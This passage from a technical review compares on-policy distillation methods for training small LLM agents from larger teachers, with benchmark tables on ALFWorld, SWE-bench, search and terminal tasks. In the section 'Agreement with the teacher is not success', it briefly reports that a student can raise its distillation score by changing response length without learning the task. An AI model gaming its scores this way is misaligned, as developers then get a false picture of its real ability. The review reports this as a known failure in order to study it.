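| Student's | Teacher's | 75.2% | 79.2% | 76.9% |
| Teacher's | Student's | 72.5% | 76.9% | 74.5% |
| Student's | Student's | 65.0% | 71.4% | 70.1% |

Combining the student's history with the teacher's command gave the highest success rate in 10 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, with an average lead of about 2 points over using the teacher's text for both. Using the student's text for both, as in on-policy distillation, was worst in all 12, at 4 to 14 points below the first combination.

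A further test suggests why the teacher should write the whole command. Gao and colleagues took student histories that contained an uncorrected error and asked a judge model whether the teacher's next action was appropriate. For Qwen3-8B, it was appropriate in 80.2% of cases when the teacher wrote the whole turn. This fell to 70.7% when the teacher had to continue from the student's reasoning, and to 56.2% when it also had to finish the student's half-written command. In on-policy distillation, the teacher always has to continue from what the student has written.

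The student's histories provide more mistakes to correct. They contained an unresolved error in 83% to 85% of training examples, compared with 14% to 19% for the teacher's histories. When the researchers restarted the trained Qwen3-14B students from the same faulty histories, the student trained on student histories and teacher commands corrected the most errors and completed the most tasks.

In this best combination, the teacher's command is only a label and the environment never executes it. Much of the benefit that Li and colleagues found may therefore come from the teacher's whole-turn labels rather than from its control of the run. Training on the teacher's labels while the student controls every turn would help separate the two effects, although a weak student might then produce few usable runs. Takeovers still have an advantage over labels, because they show the student a complete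 recovery instead of one step from each state, and the tests can confirm that the recovery worked.

Gao and colleagues' tasks allowed at most 32 actions, and the teacher was no larger than the student, so the ranking could change for a small student learning from a much larger teacher on an 80-turn coding task. They also write that training on fully student-written trajectories left students with fewer repeated failures and planning mistakes, but their table shows the most of both for that method.

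Mixing the combinations worked better than using the best one alone. For Qwen3-14B, an equal mix of all four raised success rates by 0.5 to 3.3 points over using only student histories with teacher commands. Leaving out the fully student-written examples made the mixture worse, even though they did poorly on their own.

The order of the examples also affected results on three benchmarks. Students learned fastest when most of the fully teacher-written examples came in the first half of training. Their final scores were highest when that ordering was combined with putting most of the fully student-written examples in the second half. This favors a schedule like Guided-OPD's, in which the teacher's control fades to zero, over one that leaves the teacher with 60% of the turns. Nobody seems to have compared the two schedules on long coding tasks.

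## How much long-horizon ability a distilled agent keeps

Distilled agents sometimes come close to their teachers' overall scores, but those scores don't show whether they come equally close on long tasks. The closest thing to a test of task length compared one-part and two-part versions of the same chore. Agents trained with ordinary on-policy distillation lost more of the teacher's ability on the two-part version. Letting the teacher take over during training removed much of that loss.

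### A fair test

A fair test would give the student and the teacher the same tasks, tools, turn limits and number of attempts. It would then group the tasks by length and compare the two agents within each group. The test has to measure length by something other than the student's runs, such as the time a person needs. A stuck agent often keeps going until it reaches the turn limit, so counting its turns would make easy tasks it failed look long.

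Comparing success rates in percentage points can mislead. Suppose the teacher and student both follow the constant-hazard model, with 50% horizons of four hours for the teacher and one hour for the student.

| Task length | Teacher | Student | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 84% | 12 points |
| 1 hour | 84% | 50% | 34 points |
| 4 hours | 50% | 6% | 44 points |
| 16 hours | 6% | Almost 0% | 6 points |

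The gap widens and then narrows, although the student fails four times as often per hour of work throughout. A better measure is the ratio

$$r(t) = \frac{\ln S_{\text{student}}(t)}{\ln S_{\text{teacher}}(t)}$$

where $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$. In this example $r$ is 4 at every length. A flat $r$ means the student has lost a fixed share of its teacher's horizon. If errors compound more in the student than in the teacher, $r$ rises with length.

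### One object or two

The distillation studies described so far mostly report one score per benchmark. Liu and colleagues also report ALFWorld scores for each type of household chore. In their method, the teacher replaces a student's turn more often when the two disagree. Their teacher has 4 billion parameters, and their students have 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion.

| Chore | Teacher | 1.7B, ordinary distillation | 1.7B, teacher takeovers | 0.6B, ordinary distillation | 0.6B, teacher takeovers |
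|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place one object | 87.5% | 85.5% | 93.7% | 65.2% | 73.5% |
| Place two objects | 66.2% | 38.7% | 69.1% | 18.5% | 48.8% |
| Clean and place | 35.5% | 34.7% | 41.2% | 14.8% | 22.4% |
| Heat and place | 57.6% | 21.7% | 62.0% | 4.5% | 41.8% |
| Cool and place | 46.4% | 47.6% | 56.0% | 27.4% | 36.2% |
| Examine under a lamp | 83.3% | 22.2% | 73.7% | 6.8% | 53.4% |

The first two rows come closest to testing the effect of task length, because placing two objects is roughly the first chore done twice. After ordinary distillation, $r$ rises from 1.2 on the first chore to 2.3 on the second for the larger student, and from 3.2 to 4.1 for the smaller one. With teacher takeovers, the smaller student's $r$ falls from 2.3 to 1.7. The larger student's $r$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but it still does slightly better than its teacher on both chores.

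This fits the idea that errors compound more in a student trained by ordinary distillation, but the other rows complicate it. Cleaning, heating and cooling an object take a similar series of actions, yet the larger student matches its teacher on cleaning and cooling and trails by 36 points on heating. It trails by 61 points on examining an object under a lamp, which isn't obviously a longer task than the others. The student succeeded at that task 36.1% of the time before any training, so ordinary distillation made it worse. ALFWorld's official test sets also have only about 140 tasks each, spread over six types. Task length is probably one of several things that determine how much ability a student loses.

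### Overall scores on coding tasks

For coding agents, we have only overall scores. Li and colleagues don't include their 30-billion-parameter teacher in their main results, so we can't tell how much of its ability their students kept. Two other studies tested both student and teacher on SWE-bench Verified.

| Study | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
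| Yang and colleagues, cloning | 6.8% | 40.2% | 58.2% | 65% |
| Hou and colleagues, prefix replay with student mistakes | 53.2% | 59.5% | 67.2% | 45% |

The second student ends with 89% of its teacher's score, but it started with 79%, so most of its final score came from its earlier training. Runs in this study averaged 85 turns, which makes it the best evidence here that a student a third of its teacher's size can do well on long tasks. We can't tell from it whether the 7.7-point gap between student and teacher comes mostly from the longest tasks.

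### Transfer or merging

Several recent production models use on-policy distillation, but often for purposes other than transferring ability to a smaller model. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) lists three uses: transferring a capability, consolidating several experts and retaining skills that further training would damage. Only the first shows whether a smaller model can acquire a stronger one's ability.

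The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes the second use in detail. Kuaishou first trained five specialists, for software engineering, general tool use, terminal work, web coding and general knowledge. It then combined them in three steps:

1. The student learned from rollouts written by the specialists, by ordinary behavior cloning. This brought it close enough to them for their scores to be useful.
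2. The student attempted tasks itself, and the specialist for each task's domain scored every token using reverse KL.
3. During this scoring, the program gave less weight to tokens where student and specialist had drifted apart, and cut off the rest of the rollout if the drift continued.

To measure drift, the program lists each model's $k$ most likely tokens and calculates the share that appears in both lists. If $k$ is 10 and the lists share six tokens, the overlap is 0.6. When the overlap stays below a threshold for a set number of tokens in a row, later tokens no longer affect the student's parameters.

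Suppose the coding student has made three bad edits by turn 20 and the specialist no longer predicts anything like its next command. Truncation protects the student from unreliable scores at that point, but the student then learns nothing about recovering from its errors. That ability has to come from the first step or from the specialists' behavior. Overlap can also miss failures, because two models that both expect a failing command to repeat will agree almost perfectly.

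Kuaishou tested the finished model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. GLM-5.2 is a competing Chinese model, and Opus 4.8 is an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced.

| Benchmark | KAT-Coder-V2.5 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 65.2 | 62.1 | 69.2 |
| KAT Code Bench (Kuaishou's own) | 53.1 | 50.3 | 57.3 |
| PinchBench (tool use) | 94.9 | 87.0 | 93.5 |
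| KAT Claw Bench (Kuaishou's own, tool use) | 85.5 | 86.8 | 90.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 60.7 | 77.9 | 84.6 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 50.3 | 50.5 | 53.5 |

These are good scores for an agent, but they don't measure what distillation preserved. Measuring that would require each specialist's score beside the merged model's, and the score of a version trained without the distillation stage. The low result on Terminal-Bench could mean that the terminal specialist was weak or that some of the specialist's skill was lost in the merger. The specialists are probably the same size as the student, since Kuaishou compares its method with averaging the models' parameters, which only works for models with the same architecture.

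Two other large models use distillation in similar ways. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the last stage of the model's training uses its earlier checkpoints as teachers to recover skills it lost while training on later goals. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4 as merging several experts into one student, which learns to match their probabilities over the whole vocabulary on its own rollouts.

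Meta's Muse Glimmer is a clearer case of transfer. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter agent that is small enough to run on a user's device and was trained from the larger Muse Spark by on-policy distillation combined with reinforcement learning. Muse Glimmer and the smaller Qwen3 models show that developers consider transfer to a smaller model worth doing in production. Measuring how much of Muse Spark's ability on long tasks Muse Glimmer keeps would require comparing the two models by task length.

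### Is the student too small?

A student model's size isn't always what limits it, since the same student can end up with very different abilities depending on its teacher and training method. When Liu and colleagues replaced their 4-billion-parameter teacher with a 32-billion-parameter one, the 1.7-billion-parameter student's success rate in ScienceWorld rose from 27.5% to 56.3%, so the student's size evidently wasn't the reason for the lower score. Some loss still seems unavoidable, because a small network can't store everything a large one does.

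Coding results support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter student model scored 29.8%, compared with 20.6% for SWE-Gym-32B, an older agent with four times as many parameters that trained on the same collection of tasks. This is only rough evidence because the two agents had different base models and teachers.

A stronger teacher isn't always better, though. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested several teachers with a 1.7-billion-parameter student, and the student improved least with the highest-scoring teacher. Weaker teachers produced quick gains that soon leveled off. The most effective teachers were more capable than the student but reasoned in ways it could learn to follow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related finding for cloning, that small students can learn more from a smaller teacher's short reasoning than from a large teacher's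 long reasoning.

Something similar happens with agents that work in a command-line terminal. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) collected 8,100 successful rollouts from each of several teachers on a common set of tasks and trained the same students on each teacher's rollouts. The teachers with the best benchmark scores didn't always produce the best students. For the most effective teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, the researchers also compared its shortest successful rollouts with its longest. The longest averaged 3.8 turns with errors, compared with 2.7 for the shortest, so they contained more examples of carrying on after a mistake, but they produced weaker students. These examples may have helped so little because the mistakes were the teacher's, not the student's.

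A student's size may matter more the longer it has to work alone. *DASH-OPD* (2026), which passes control back and forth between teacher and student, measured how often the student kept control after getting it back. In ALFWorld, a student with 1.7 billion parameters kept it for at least three turns 84% of the time, and one with 4 billion did so 91% of the time. For five turns, the figures were 54% and 73%, so the gap grew from 7 to 19 points. It also grew in ScienceWorld, from 4 to 11 points, but stayed at 10 in WebShop. Whether a student loses control depends on how far its probabilities are from the teacher's, and it can differ from the teacher without failing.

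### Long contexts and unfinished tasks

A student may also run out of context for its transcript. Li and colleagues gave their DAgger-style 4-billion-parameter student 466 tasks, and context overflow explains only about 6 of its failures, while in more than 300 it submitted a patch that didn't work. A long transcript can still degrade a model's performance well before it overflows the context.

Long runs also expose faults in the training software that are unrelated to the student's ability. Kuaishou found that in about 40% of samples from tasks of around 200 turns, converting the transcript to text and back changed some of the tokens, so the model would have been trained on tokens it hadn't written. In an early audit, about 16% of rollouts contained at least one failure caused by the test environment. Kuaishou reduced such errors to below 2%, and crashes during reinforcement learning became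 about ten times rarer. A smaller lab could easily mistake faults like these for a limit of distillation.

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also copy the teacher's bad habits, such as failing to finish tasks. In the three environments of *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026), the teacher ran out of turns in 36% to 57% of its attempts. A student trained by ordinary on-policy distillation took about as many turns and ran out almost as often. Training with a repaired version of the teacher roughly halved how often the student ran out. This student spent fewer turns searching and about as many on the task itself, so it finished more often than the teacher whose scores it had learned from.

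### Agreement with the teacher is not success

A student trained to agree with its teacher rather than to succeed can leave tasks unfinished. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, students trained with ordinary distillation and those trained with teacher takeovers had similar losses late in training but different success rates in ALFWorld. One explanation, from *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026), is that correcting the token where student and teacher differ most may not improve anything the student does afterwards. The paper's method therefore first checks whether the teacher's guidance at a given turn improves the student's later behavior.

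Students can also improve their scores without learning the task. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* reports that a student can raise its total score by changing the length of its responses, because the scores add up over tokens.

Rewarding the agent for finishing tasks avoids these problems, which is the main argument for following distillation with reinforcement learning. In a coding task, for example, the reward can depend on whether a patch passes the test suite, regardless of whether the teacher would have written it.

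### Distillation first, then reinforcement learning

The opposing argument is that reinforcement learning on long tasks can hardly begin without distillation. Many reinforcement learning methods compare several attempts at the same task, and the student learns nothing if every attempt fails. A student that succeeds 2% of the time has a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. If distillation first raises its success rate to 20%, that chance rises to 83%.

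Ye, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods separately and together in *OPDSearch+*. Their student was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that answers questions using up to four Wikipedia searches. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, which they hadn't trained to search. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over three sets of single-hop questions, which need one fact, and four sets of multi-hop questions, which require the agent to connect several facts.

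| Training of the 3B student | Single-hop | Multi-hop | All seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the teacher's correct runs | 41.6% | 25.6% | 32.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 44.3% | 30.8% | 36.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.4% | 23.1% | 35.2% |
| Both at the same time | 44.4% | 30.8% | 36.6% |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 50.5% | 35.4% | 41.9% |
| On-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning | 52.0% | 38.1% | 44.0% |
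| Teacher | 46.8% | 34.7% | 39.9% |

Distillation alone did better than reinforcement learning alone on multi-hop questions, but worse on single-hop ones. Ye and colleagues think this is because the teacher could already break a complicated question into parts, while a small model would have to learn this by trial and error. Distillation alone kept 89% of the teacher's score on multi-hop questions, compared with 95% on single-hop ones.

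Distillation and reinforcement learning contributed similar amounts. Adding reinforcement learning after distillation raised the student's score by 7.5 points, and starting from distillation raised it by 8.8 points over reinforcement learning alone. Most of the 8.8-point gain didn't require on-policy data, because starting from cloning instead gained 6.6 points. Training on the student's own states added about 2 more points, at least on a task with no more than four searches.

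The combined student beat its teacher by 4 points, which was probably easier because the teacher had no search training. In Alibaba's comparison, where the possible teachers had already been trained with reinforcement learning, distillation alone did better than reinforcement learning from the same starting point. This suggests that a student can skip most of the reinforcement learning if its teacher has already done it. If the teacher has never practiced the task, the student needs its own rewards to do much better than the teacher.

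Other work supports distilling before reinforcement learning. *Muse Glimmer 30B* reports that adding on-policy distillation between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning consistently improved the final results. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) found the same on reasoning problems, sometimes even when distillation alone had barely raised the student's accuracy. Reverse KL gave the better student before reinforcement learning but forward KL gave the better one afterwards, so comparing them only after distillation would have led to the wrong choice. Under both divergences, training on the student's rollouts beat training on the teacher's.

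Distilling after reinforcement learning has been studied less. Ye and colleagues didn't test it, and Kuaishou and the developers of GLM-5 do it mainly to combine or restore skills. In *Counterfactual Distillation*, Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026) alternated the two methods. Their agent reviews an attempt, identifies a bad decision and writes itself advice, then returns to that point and acts again with the advice in view. Training teaches it to choose the new action without the advice. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, they introduced this step when further reinforcement learning had almost stopped helping. Alternating the two then gave a success rate 8 points higher than continued reinforcement learning. This shows that distillation can still help after reinforcement learning, although the agent was learning from its own corrections rather than from a larger model.

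Ye and colleagues trained on both objectives at once and got almost exactly the same result as with distillation alone, which they attribute to interference between the two objectives. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* also combines them, but reports that the agent became better at searching while keeping its general skills. Its method distills from experts in several domains, partly to prevent forgetting, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

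### New tasks, new tools and longer tasks

Five of the seven question sets in *OPDSearch+* were not used in training. On those five, reinforcement learning alone averaged 33.1% and distillation alone 36.8%. On the two sets used in training, reinforcement learning led 40.6% to 35.9%. The number of hops explains this pattern better than familiarity does, because three of the five new sets are multi-hop, and reinforcement learning was ahead by 3 and 7 points on the two new single-hop sets. The student that had both kinds of training averaged 42.8% on the new sets, slightly above the teacher's 40.7%, so its gains weren't limited to the sets it was trained on.

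In ALFWorld, agents score only modestly lower in new rooms than in familiar ones. The drop in *TCOD* was about 5 points for the 3-billion-parameter student trained by ordinary distillation and about 9 points for its teacher. Imitation doesn't seem to have made the student more sensitive to new rooms than its teacher.

New tools are a harder test, and there is little evidence on them. Li and colleagues trained their students on SWE-Gym tasks and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, but kept the same software interface. Kuaishou warns that an agent trained with one interface can learn its conventions instead of the task, and that it then makes many more formatting errors when the tool-call format changes. To prevent this, Kuaishou varied the tool names, formats and control software during training. Its main evaluation used Claude Code, which was also one of the training interfaces, so the scores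 don't show how well this worked. The *SWE-smith* agent scored about 4 points lower in Lauffer and colleagues' setup than in its developers' own, which gives some idea of the possible loss.

The studies described here mostly test students on tasks about as long as those they trained on. Good results on these tasks may not carry over to longer ones, which can require skills that shorter tasks don't, such as summarizing old work before the context fills up or noticing on turn 70 that a decision from turn 10 was wrong. A direct test would train a student on tasks of up to 40 turns, then give both the student and its teacher tasks that need 80.
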